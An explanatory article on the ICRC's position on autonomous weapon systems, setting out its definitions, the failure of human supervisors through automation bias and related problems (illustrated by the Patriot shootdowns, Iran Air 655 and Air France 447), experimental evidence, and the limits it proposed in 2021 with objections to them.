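# The ICRC's position on automation bias and limits on autonomy in weapons

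## What the ICRC means by an autonomous weapon and by human control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a neutral humanitarian organisation, based in Geneva, that protects and assists people caught up in war. Since 2015 it has pressed governments to agree limits on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which are weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC holds that a human supervisor is necessary but does not guarantee control, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and assume that its output is correct. This argument depends on what the ICRC counts as an autonomous weapon and what it thinks the law of war requires of the person who uses one.

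### The ICRC and the law of war

The ICRC was founded in 1863. States adopted the first Geneva Convention on its initiative a year later, according to the ICRC's *Our mandate and mission*, and the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 now bind every state. These conventions are central to international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and protects civilians and fighters who are no longer fighting. ICRC staff visit prisoners of war, bring relief to civilians and remind warring parties of their obligations, usually in confidence.

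The organisation also helps to write the law. The ICRC's (2025) current statutes list "to prepare any development" of IHL among its tasks. The ICRC (2017) explains that in practice it consults governments and drafts texts, which diplomatic conferences then discuss and amend. The first drafts of the Geneva Conventions were produced this way. Only states adopt treaties, so when the ICRC recommends a ban on a class of weapon, the recommendation relies on the organisation's reputation and has no legal force.

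The ICRC's argument about autonomous weapons rests on three existing rules. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sets them out. The ICRC produced the report jointly with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, but its four authors do not speak for either body. The rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the attacker expects the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target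 turns out not to be military or the harm looks disproportionate.

One reason people, and not the weapon, must apply these rules is formal. The duties fall on the parties to a conflict, and since states and armed groups are abstractions, a human being has to decide for them. A weapon has no legal duties and cannot be held responsible for a violation. Boulanin and colleagues treat this formal reason as undisputed.

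The other reason is the kind of judgement involved. Expected civilian deaths and expected military advantage have no common unit, so no formula fixes how much of one outweighs the other. Distinction also requires judgement, because the facts it depends on can change. A house stops being a military objective once enemy troops no longer use it. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief acting for private gain remains protected from attack, but one acting to help the enemy is a lawful target for as long as the act lasts. On a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much the same as one about to aim it.

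Some experts dispute this second reason. At a June 2019 workshop that informed the joint report, some participants held that better engineering could one day overcome all these difficulties, and that the more sophisticated the weapon, the less control its user would need during an attack. Others held that IHL requires human judgement whatever the technology can do, which is also the ICRC's view. Both groups still accepted that users must, at a minimum, control the weapon's settings, the environment in which they use it, and the way they interact with it.

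### One question, four weapons

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a technical paper, defines an autonomous weapon system by its autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. After someone switches the weapon on, its sensors pick up heat, movement, shape, speed or a radar signal. The weapon fires if the reading matches its target profile, the general sensor pattern that triggers it. The user does not choose the specific target, and usually does not know what it will be or exactly when and where the weapon will hit it.

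The ICRC's official position on autonomous weapon systems (AWS) defines them by whether a person chooses the specific target (ICRC, 2021). If a person chooses it, the weapon is not an AWS, even if there is a delay between the choice and the impact, or the weapon can navigate by itself or lock on to a target that someone has already picked.

An anti-personnel mine fits the definition because the soldier who lays it chooses the place, but whoever steps there sets it off. The ICRC therefore treats mines as crude autonomous weapons.

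The ICRC's definition also covers a warship's last line of defence against missiles. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes how the Phalanx, an American gun system, checks whether an object detected by its radar is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed lies between two limits that the crew can adjust. In autonomous operation, the gun can then engage the object. An officer may be watching and may be able to abort, but no officer selected that particular target. Many air defence systems also have a mode in which an operator must approve every launch. A system used in that mode falls outside the definition, so whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how it is used as well as on its hardware.

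A remotely piloted armed drone is outside the definition. It may fly and navigate autonomously, but a distant operator selects the target and fires.

Sentry guns are hard to classify. Some states have put guns on borders and around bases that detect and select people automatically, then pass control to an operator, who decides whether to shoot. The ICRC does not count these guns as AWS because a person must specifically authorise the force. Yet the machine found the human target, and the operator may have done no more than agree. Manufacturers have also offered versions that fire without an operator's approval, and the ICRC points out that a software upgrade, or just a change of military doctrine, could turn a gun that needs approval into one that does not. Boulanin and colleagues leave open whether approving a machine's proposal is enough human engagement in a decision to use force. The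 same question applies to AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS), which the ICRC also leaves outside its definition. These systems analyse data and give people assessments or recommendations, for example about whom to attack.

None of these cases depends on artificial intelligence. A mine has no computer, and engineers at Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the first automatic air defence system during the Second World War. Existing autonomous weapons mostly follow simple rules. The ICRC wrote in 2025 that such weapons "may, but need not" use AI.

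The ICRC used to define autonomous weapons more narrowly. *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies* (Kellenberger and Spoerri, 2012) includes a September 2011 speech by Jakob Kellenberger, then the ICRC's president. He called sentry guns and certain mines "automated" and kept the word "autonomous" for weapons that could learn or adapt, which he said nobody had yet fielded. By 2019 the ICRC regarded the two words as interchangeable for its legal analysis. The wider definition includes equipment that navies have relied on for decades, so a ban on everything it covers would be hard to defend, and the ICRC does not ask for one. But it also lets the ICRC argue from experience with real weapons instead of guesses about future ones.

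In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen used open sources to identify 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting, though they did not claim the count was complete. In 50 of them, the software only advised an operator, who decided whether to engage. Another 49 could engage targets without an operator's direct involvement, and the ICRC counts these as AWS under its own definition. For 31 more, mostly air defences, the researchers could not tell which of these applied. The remaining 24 were almost all unarmed surveillance systems that passed target information to others.

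The figures are old, but the pattern still matters to the ICRC's case. Most of the 49 systems defended ships, vehicles or bases against incoming projectiles, and their crews used the autonomous mode only when a human would react too slowly. The only offensive type known to attack autonomously was the loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone that searches an area for a target. Target recognition was rudimentary. Software identified tanks by shape and height, missiles by speed or radio emissions, and submarines by sound.

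### Reliability and predictability

If the user does not choose the target, it matters a great deal how well the user can foresee what the weapon will do. The ICRC's 2019 paper distinguishes reliability from predictability. Reliability is how consistently a weapon works as intended without failing. Predictability is how well a user can know what a weapon will do, and with what effects, in given circumstances. A weapon that works every time may still have effects its user cannot foresee, while the general effects of a weapon that often breaks down may be predictable when it does work.

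The ICRC then distinguishes a narrow sense of predictability, which is knowing the process by which the weapon carries out its task, from a broad sense, which is knowing the outcome.

An anti-personnel mine can be highly reliable and easy to understand, yet unpredictable in its effects. A good mine detonates whenever enough weight presses on it, but the person who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. The victim may be a soldier this week or a farmer years later. This unpredictability severely harmed civilians and led states to prohibit anti-personnel mines in 1997.

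The second example is a loitering weapon built to destroy radars. Even if it detects every radar signal of the programmed type, attacks nothing else, and never malfunctions, the user does not know which radar it will strike, where or when, or whether civilians are nearby.

IHL is concerned with outcomes, and a commander cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage without some idea of where the explosion will be. Tests showing that a weapon follows its rules every time therefore answer only part of the legal question. With machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, the user may also not know how the software reaches its output. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain to "blind firing".

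Both properties depend on the task and the surroundings as well as the hardware, so a weapon that behaves predictably in one place may not do so in another. Designers already allow for this. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that the Phalanx at sea can engage fast attack boats as well as missiles, while the Centurion, a land-based system of the same family, can engage only incoming projectiles. They attribute the difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. Autonomy reduces users' ability to foresee what a weapon will do, but they can regain some of it by restricting the target type, the area and the time for which the weapon is active.

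### Forms of human control

In this debate, human control means the measures by which users foresee and limit a weapon's effects and make their own judgement about a specific attack. Boulanin and colleagues turn this into two requirements. Users must be reasonably certain what the weapon will do where they use it, and they must exercise judgement and intent in the particular attack. Under the second requirement, design choices cannot replace the users' judgement about a specific target at the time of the attack, even if the designers claim to have anticipated everything.

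The ICRC borrows three terms from robotics to describe the relation between operator and machine. Under direct control, a person operates the system's functions continuously, either on site or remotely. Under shared control, the person handles some functions while the machine handles others under the person's supervision. An armed drone, for example, may steer itself while its operator does the targeting. Under supervisory control, the machine performs the task while the person watches, gives instructions and takes over if necessary. Civilian engineers use supervisory control in space and deep under the sea, where signals arrive too late for a person to steer the machine. It works only if supervisors can tell in advance when they will need to step in, so it requires a fairly predictable environment.

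Human Rights Watch developed a second, overlapping vocabulary in 2012. A weapon with a human in the loop applies force only after a person chooses or approves each target. A weapon with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person supervises and can veto or stop it. A weapon with a human out of the loop needs no human input or interaction. A weapon with a human on the loop still falls within the ICRC's definition, because the supervisor can veto an attack but does not choose the target.

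The ICRC says a supervisor on the loop can have an effect only if they are continuously aware of the situation, have enough time to intervene, and have a working means of doing so, such as a communication link or a physical control. Time is often short. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the British Rapier air defence system needed six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. The ICRC concluded in 2019 that direct or shared control, with a person doing the targeting, deals best with the unpredictability of autonomous weapon systems. It called supervision with the power to intervene and deactivate an absolute minimum, and warned that even this would not solve every problem.

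### From first concern to a call for binding rules

The ICRC reached its present position over about ten years.

- 2011: The ICRC dates its first public expression of concern about AWS to this year, the year of Kellenberger's speech.
- 2014: In March it brought together representatives of 21 states and 13 independent experts. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014) presented the highlights in May to states meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 UN treaty under which governments have discussed AWS ever since.
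- 2015: It began to urge states to set internationally agreed limits, without saying whether these should be law, policy standards or shared practice.
- August 2019: It published the technical paper on human control, which grew out of a round table with robotics and AI specialists the year before. The conclusions are the ICRC's own and do not necessarily reflect the specialists' views.
- June 2020: The joint report with SIPRI appeared, with practical proposals for human control in the authors' own names.
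- 12 May 2021: The ICRC settled the question it had left open and recommended new legally binding rules, which would prohibit some AWS and restrict the rest.

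## Why a human supervisor may fail to control a weapon

Even a supervisor who has the awareness, time and means to intervene may fail to control an autonomous weapon. The ICRC argues in its 2019 technical paper that this is because people oversee machines badly. In the 2020 joint report, Boulanin and colleagues also call people "by default bad supervisors" of autonomous systems, since human attention wanders and automation gives people less to focus on.

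### Taking back control

The three conditions are harder to meet than they look. Most civilian robots that could hurt someone have an emergency stop, but stopping can be dangerous. An aircraft cannot halt in mid-air, and a self-driving car that brakes suddenly on a busy motorway may cause a crash. The ICRC therefore asks whether and when "safe takeover" is possible. The operator has to know what the machine is doing and what is happening around it.

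The ICRC concludes that human supervision of a weapon may be meaningful only if the operator has time, before the weapon fires, to choose among options, override it or switch it off. It suggests designing weapons so that they always alert the operator and leave enough time to respond. However, militaries use an air defence system's autonomous mode for its speed, and a guaranteed pause would remove much of that advantage.

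### Four kinds of failure

The ICRC lists three problems that remain when the conditions are met: automation bias, lack of situational awareness and the moral buffer. Boulanin and colleagues add under-trust, and they describe the loss of awareness as the out-of-the-loop problem. An imaginary air defence crew tracking an aircraft shows how the four differ:

- Automation bias: the software wrongly labels an airliner as a missile, and the operator accepts the label without checking it.
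- Under-trust: the software correctly shows that the aircraft is no threat, but the operator disregards it, perhaps because of earlier false alarms or a confusing display.
- The out-of-the-loop problem: the operator has watched passively for hours. When the alarm sounds, there is too little time to work out what is going on and act.
- The moral buffer: the operator has doubts but lets the attack go ahead, feeling that the machine is responsible for the result.

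Automation bias means trusting a machine too much, and under-trust means trusting it too little. The out-of-the-loop problem can occur even when an operator judges the machine's reliability accurately, because the operator may still be unable to catch up with events in time. The moral buffer, an idea from a 2006 article by the engineer Mary Cummings, concerns responsibility. Cummings argued that users may come to see a highly automated system as a legitimate authority.

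In practice, these failures occur together. An operator who trusts a machine too much stops watching it closely and so knows less about the situation when something goes wrong.

### Why a reliable machine can be harder to supervise

Boulanin and colleagues say that operators pay less attention to a system the more reliable they believe it to be. This risk is greatest when they have other tasks or must monitor several systems.

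In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, 40 people used a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse than the others at noticing its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures well in either condition.

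The experiment suggests that people relax when a machine behaves the same way for long enough and they are busy with something else. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found a similar pattern, with people making more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Because the experiment mainly compared steady with fluctuating reliability, it does not prove that every improvement in a machine makes people worse at supervising it.

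A more reliable machine may still be safer overall, even with a less attentive supervisor. Suppose one system makes 100 errors and its alert supervisor catches 80, while a better system makes 10 and its complacent supervisor catches three. Twenty errors get through in the first case and seven in the second. This does not refute the ICRC's argument, which concerns how much protection the supervisor adds. If the better system's errors kill civilians, a supervisor who catches three in ten is a weak safeguard.

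### The Patriot shootdowns

In automatic mode, the American air defence system Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Boulanin and colleagues quote a general who described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". They attribute both incidents to the out-of-the-loop problem.

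Their main source is John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems and led the US Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) agrees that the crews had to scramble to understand the situation, but he also reports that over-reliance on automation was a major contributor. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, quotes the general's own concern about "unwarranted trust in automation". The single label in the 2020 report is therefore too narrow.

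Patriot's automatic mode borrowed its firing logic from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. The Army at first advised against using automatic mode, but Patriot's use against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made commanders more confident in it. Hawley warned against this confidence in an unpublished paper in 1992. The Army nevertheless cut crews' training and experience, and held that they should trust the system without question.

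The two shootdowns also differed. The software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. After that shootdown, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that targets could be checked again before firing, but left the system in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, the order caused a launch. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit the F-18.

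That officer was actively involved but did not know, or forgot in the moment, that making the launchers ready would make them fire. This fits the ICRC's wider category, lack of situational awareness, better than it fits the idea of a bored operator who reacts too late.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more of the blame on how the Army bought and developed the software. Patriot's equipment for telling friend from foe worked poorly, as training exercises had already shown. Testers had also found that the system could mistake aircraft for radar-homing missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. Ding doubts that even experienced crews could have made much difference, because they had so little time and information to overrule the system. If so, the crews lacked the basic conditions for supervision, and over-trust added to the problem.

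### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner, but the captain decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous attack in the ICRC's sense. Boulanin and colleagues present this as a case of under-trust, in which the crew overrode good information from a machine.

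The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives this reading some support. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the Navy's inquiry and wrote that Aegis had worked as designed and its sensor data were accurate. The airliner was climbing, but some 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, a crew member began reporting that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might.

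Under-trust, however, implies that the machine gave a correct answer and the crew rejected it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. But according to Crowe's endorsement, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, which remained "a matter for human judgment". The crew also believed one misleading reading too readily. An operator picked up a military identification code and announced an F-14 fighter, but the airliner was not sending that code. The equipment may have detected another aircraft because the operator had left it aimed at the airport.

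Explanations of the altitude error also differ. The official investigations pointed to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress misread evidence to fit what they expect, in this case an Iranian air attack. Ding reports that later analysts gave more weight to overloaded operators and awkward displays. The screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this.

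By another account, Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. A crew member who asked about the old number would have received the Navy aircraft's accurate altitude instead of the airliner's. In this account, the crew trusted Aegis, and a confusing interface misled them.

Crowe doubted that the altitude report was decisive. The captain had less than five minutes to decide, was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and faced an approaching aircraft that did not answer his warnings. But Crowe was not a detached judge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, and the inquiry found both statements wrong. The case shows that people can misread accurate data under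 pressure, but it is a poor example of under-trust.

### Air France Flight 447

The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 fits its label much better. Ice blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They put the aircraft into a stall and did not recognise that it was stalling. It hit the sea about four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

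The ICRC uses the crash to show that returning control to a person can be catastrophic if that person does not know the current situation. The pilots were trained and had full authority over the aircraft, working controls and several minutes to act, which is longer than an air defence crew may get. The comparison has limits because a weapon's supervisor often has to stop an action, while the pilots had to take over a difficult task and continue it.

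### Experiments on military decisions

Accidents show that these failures happen, but not how often. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. After five practice rounds, participants saw ten partly obscured aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

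Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But some of the advice was correct, so a changed answer is not necessarily a sign of automation bias.

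Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They counted how often people switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI, using only the easier rounds with AI advice.

| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
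| Average score in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated share when the AI was wrong, after adjustment for background | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely to follow bad advice, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores and knowledge of AI. This gives some support to the view that military education helps. The last row, which Kahn and colleagues call "algorithm aversion", is less informative because it probably includes many people who already had the right answer and kept it. The number of rounds counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

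The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) as when they described it as still in training (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but in this experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. The result also fits the worry that a reputation for reliability makes people less vigilant.

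*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which people had to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians and decide whether to kill them. Participants reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random.

### From the laboratory to trained crews

Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on software that explains its output. Nine found automation bias and four did not. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the others had paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake.

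But these studies were far removed from the conditions of operating a missile battery. The West Point cadets were students answering a 12-minute survey, and they had never run an air defence system. The survey tested errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Someone supervising a weapon that acts by itself is more exposed to errors of omission, such as failing to step in because no alarm has sounded. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure these. The 1993 experiment did measure missed failures, but it used a simple simulator and no weapon.

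Patriot also shows that training can either reduce over-trust or increase it. Hawley says the crews did what the Army had taught them to do, which was to trust the machine. The experiments support the claim that over-trust is real and that expertise can reduce it, but they cannot show how often a trained crew would miss a weapon's mistake.

### Remedies and their limits

Boulanin and colleagues recommend keeping supervisors mentally active, for example by having them search for targets or anomalies instead of waiting for an alarm. They add that it may be better to leave targeting under a person's direct control wherever speed allows. The second remedy addresses the out-of-the-loop problem most directly, but does so by making the weapon less autonomous.

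Better displays can help too. The joint report suggests showing the system's estimate of how accurate its information is, adapting screens to the operator's skill, and making the wider situation easier to understand. After Flight 655, Crowe recommended exploring a display that would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Ding's account of Jaffe's earlier request suggests that such changes need to be made before the basic design is fixed.

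Training has to continue throughout an operator's service, because unused skills fade. Following Hawley, the joint report says operators should learn how the weapon works, where it fails, and when to doubt it. Hawley is less hopeful about what training can achieve, because the extreme situations in which a person is most needed are hard to simulate, and the Army moves Patriot operators to other jobs before they become expert. Even after the post-2003 reforms, crews made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script.

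The joint report also recommends that several people share the supervision, with separate responsibility for the targets, the surroundings and the machine. Adding people does not always add independent checks. On the *Vincennes*, three others on watch supported the mistaken report that the airliner was descending, and the inquiry could not establish whether they had reached that view separately. Boulanin and colleagues warn that sharing control may dilute each person's sense of responsibility, so a measure meant to reduce inattention could strengthen the moral buffer.

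For the number of people required, they cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

A payload is equipment that a vehicle carries, such as a camera or a weapon. Four vehicles with one payload each need nine people: one for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. Murphy and Burke found that errors may go unnoticed when there are too few people, and that having too many makes coordination harder and exposes more operators to danger.

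The ICRC expects swarms of several hundred small robots. For 300 robots with one payload each, the formula gives a crew of 601 people. No armed force is likely to staff a swarm that way, since one attraction of swarms is that a few people can direct many machines. The formula is a rule of thumb based partly on unarmed robots, and software that coordinates the vehicles might greatly reduce the number of people needed to steer them. Such software would not reduce the number of possible targets that people have to judge. A few supervisors could watch the swarm as a whole, but they could not give each attack the attention called for in the joint report, so control would depend more on limits on targets, time and place set before launch.

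## The limits the ICRC wants, and the objections to them

If people supervise autonomous weapons badly, most of the control has to come from limits on where, when and against what they use them. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of control:

- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict the type of target, the task, the area, the time and the size of the effects. They also include fail-safe mechanisms and ways to deactivate the weapon.
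- Controls on the environment confine the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while it is active.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let the user supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

The right combination of limits depends on the circumstances, but it must always preserve human control, which requires reasonable certainty about effects and human judgement in each attack.

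### One weapon in two places

The ICRC's background paper to its 2021 position contrasts the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, with a city or town. If an enemy mounted one model of military radar on both warships and trucks, a loitering weapon that homes in on that radar would need different controls in each setting.

| Kind of control | Far out at sea | Over a town |
|---|---|---|
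| Parameters | A radar that only enemy warships carry in these waters, a fixed patch of sea, two hours, one strike | The same radar model on a truck, one small site, a few minutes, one strike |
| Environment | No shipping lanes or fishing grounds nearby | Fresh evidence that civilians have left, and a way to keep them out |
| Interaction | A link for aborting the attack, and self-destruction if the link fails | A live view of the site and enough time to abort |

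At sea, the weapon's parameters and the empty surroundings provide nearly all the protection for civilians. The user does not know which warship the weapon will hit, but every possible target is a warship and almost no civilians are near enough to be hurt, so an inattentive supervisor adds little risk.

Over the town, the radar is still a military target, but it may be parked in a field or beside a school, and the weapon reacts the same way in either place. Cutting the search radius from 20 kilometres to one shrinks the area 400-fold, so checking it for civilians before launch becomes realistic. If civilians remain, someone has to look at the specific radar and its surroundings just before the strike. That person is then close to choosing the target, and the ICRC does not count a weapon as an AWS if its user chooses the target.

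An ICRC legal paper published in October 2025 explains why so much depends on the moment of launch. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon system begins. The ICRC considers each strike an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody has to act after that. The user must therefore be satisfied at activation that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it and wherever it happens. The user may consider the military advantage of several strikes together only if they belong to one operation, such as the destruction of a single air defence system. If the attacker could feasibly use another weapon that would let a person step in and spare civilians, the law may require that weapon instead.

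### The position of May 2021

The binding rules that the ICRC recommended on 12 May 2021 have three parts:

1. A ban on unpredictable AWS, meaning those designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
2. A ban on AWS "designed or used to apply force against persons".
3. Regulation of all other AWS through a combination of four kinds of restriction:
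   - limits on what the weapon may attack, for example only military objectives by nature;
   - limits on how long, over how wide an area and on what scale it operates;
   - limits on the circumstances of use, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
   - requirements for human–machine interaction, notably so that people can supervise the weapon effectively and intervene or switch it off in time.

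Some objects, such as tanks, warships and military radars, are military objectives by nature. A hotel or a bus can also become a military objective, but only while the enemy uses it or intends to use it for military purposes. The longer an AWS searches and the wider the area it covers, the greater the chance that a bus carrying soldiers at launch will be carrying civilians by the time the weapon detects it.

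The case for banning unpredictable AWS is mainly legal. Customary IHL already prohibits weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A user who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot limit the weapon's effects. The user also cannot explain afterwards why the weapon struck a particular person, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account. If this reasoning is right, such weapons are already unlawful, and a treaty would mainly settle which weapons fall into this category.

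The ICRC gives a legal argument and an ethical one for the ban on targeting people. The legal argument is that the protection of civilians, and of fighters who have surrendered or are wounded or sick, depends on conduct and intent, which can change before the strike and take too many forms to fit into a target profile. The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using AWS against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC added that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury, especially in swarms, could amount to denial of quarter, the forbidden practice of fighting so that there are no survivors.

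The ethical argument is that a morally responsible decision to kill requires a person to deliberate, because machines are not moral agents. A soldier who deliberates may hold fire even when the law permits shooting. When a sensor reading triggers the weapon, nobody deliberates about the person it kills. This objection would apply even if the weapon never made a mistake.

### Why require supervisors who may fail?

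In the 2021 text, the ICRC warns that greater speed, scale and reliance on AI will reduce operators' ability to make sense of information, deliberate on their choices and act in time, though it does not name automation bias. In response, it mostly proposes limits that people set before launch. For example, a weapon that reacts only to submarines and shuts itself down after an hour should stay within those limits whether or not its supervisor is paying attention.

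One can doubt supervisors and still require them without contradiction, as long as nobody relies on supervision to make an otherwise unacceptable attack acceptable. Even a distracted supervisor may catch some errors or notice something nobody foresaw at launch. The ICRC's 2025 wording fits this reading. The ICRC asks for supervision and the ability to intervene "to the maximum extent feasible", and for self-destruction or self-neutralisation where they are not feasible. It does not qualify the limits on targets, area and time in this way.

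An armed force might relax those other limits because a person is watching. The 2021 recommendations could allow this, since they call for "a combination" of restrictions without saying which are compulsory. Setting limits before launch also does not entirely prevent over-trust, because a commander may wrongly accept a computer's assessment that an area contains no civilians. The supervisor may then have no chance to correct the mistake.

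### Better machines

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), the legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would be premature and that critics of the weapons were not accounting for likely advances in technology.

The ICRC replies in part that people have the duty to judge an attack, whatever technology they use. The rest of its reply is a prediction that software will not reliably interpret context, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. That prediction is less certain, because AI is advancing quickly. But even perfect sensors would not remove all of the difficulty, because countries disagree about what some signals mean. France and Belgium regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to negotiate. Enemies also jam and deceive sensors, so a system that works well on a test range may not do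 so in battle.

A related claim is that AWS may comply with the law better than people do. The United States told other CCW members in a 2018 paper that autonomous functions could reduce the risk to civilians. The ICRC replies that, because a human user is responsible in either case, the proper comparison is between people using weapons against targets they choose and people using AWS against targets they have not specifically chosen. It concludes that AWS make existing difficulties worse.

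The ICRC makes the right comparison but offers no measurements to support the conclusion, and the answer may depend on how the weapon is used. An automatic gun that stops a missile heading for a crowded ship may save people no human gunner could have saved, and the ICRC's proposals would allow that gun within limits. The claim that machines do better than humans is much harder to support for weapons that find and attack people in a town.

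### What counts as "sufficiently" predictable

The word "sufficiently" leaves states room to disagree about which weapons a ban would cover. In 2025 the ICRC made the test more precise, saying that users must be able to predict a weapon's effects with reasonable certainty. This means understanding how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, how the weapon may fail, and how it responds to weather or enemy deception. The ICRC set no numerical threshold, but the rule of proportionality has none either.

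The ICRC's examples leave unclear which weapons that use machine learning the ban would cover. In one passage the ICRC is especially concerned about machine learning systems whose functioning can change after an attack has begun. In another it lists weapons that incorporate machine learning, without that qualification, among those likely to have unpredictable effects. The difference matters because engineers can freeze a trained model before use, so that it doesn't change during an attack. On the broader reading, the ban could cover many weapons that rely on modern image recognition, including some that users have tested thoroughly for a narrow task.

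### Whether existing law is enough

Several governments see no need for a treaty. The United States largely favours leaving controls to individual states in line with IHL, and Britain has also preferred to rely on existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. When the CCW's expert group on AWS completed its final report in 2026, Türkiye's delegate said that the report's references to control and human judgement create no standards beyond existing IHL, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript.

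The ICRC agrees that existing law imposes strict limits. It says that a rigorous legal review of each new weapon should produce many of the restrictions it wants. But each state conducts its own reviews, and states disagree about what the existing rules require. In June 2026 the ICRC added that new rules would help developers avoid costly redesigns.

The more firmly the ICRC insists that the law already forbids a weapon, the less a new treaty seems to add. Its best answer is that an agreed rule is easier to apply than a disputed interpretation. A clearer reading of IHL also could not settle the ethical objection to targeting people with autonomous weapons.

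### Whether a ban on targeting people goes too far

Enemy soldiers are normally lawful targets. A critic could therefore ask why a commander should not use an AWS against a remote trench known to hold only enemy fighters. The ICRC's legal argument does not fully answer this, because it identifies a significant risk of violations but does not show that every such attack would be unlawful. The remaining risk is that the weapon would attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Anyone who considers that risk manageable would have to be persuaded by the ethical argument.

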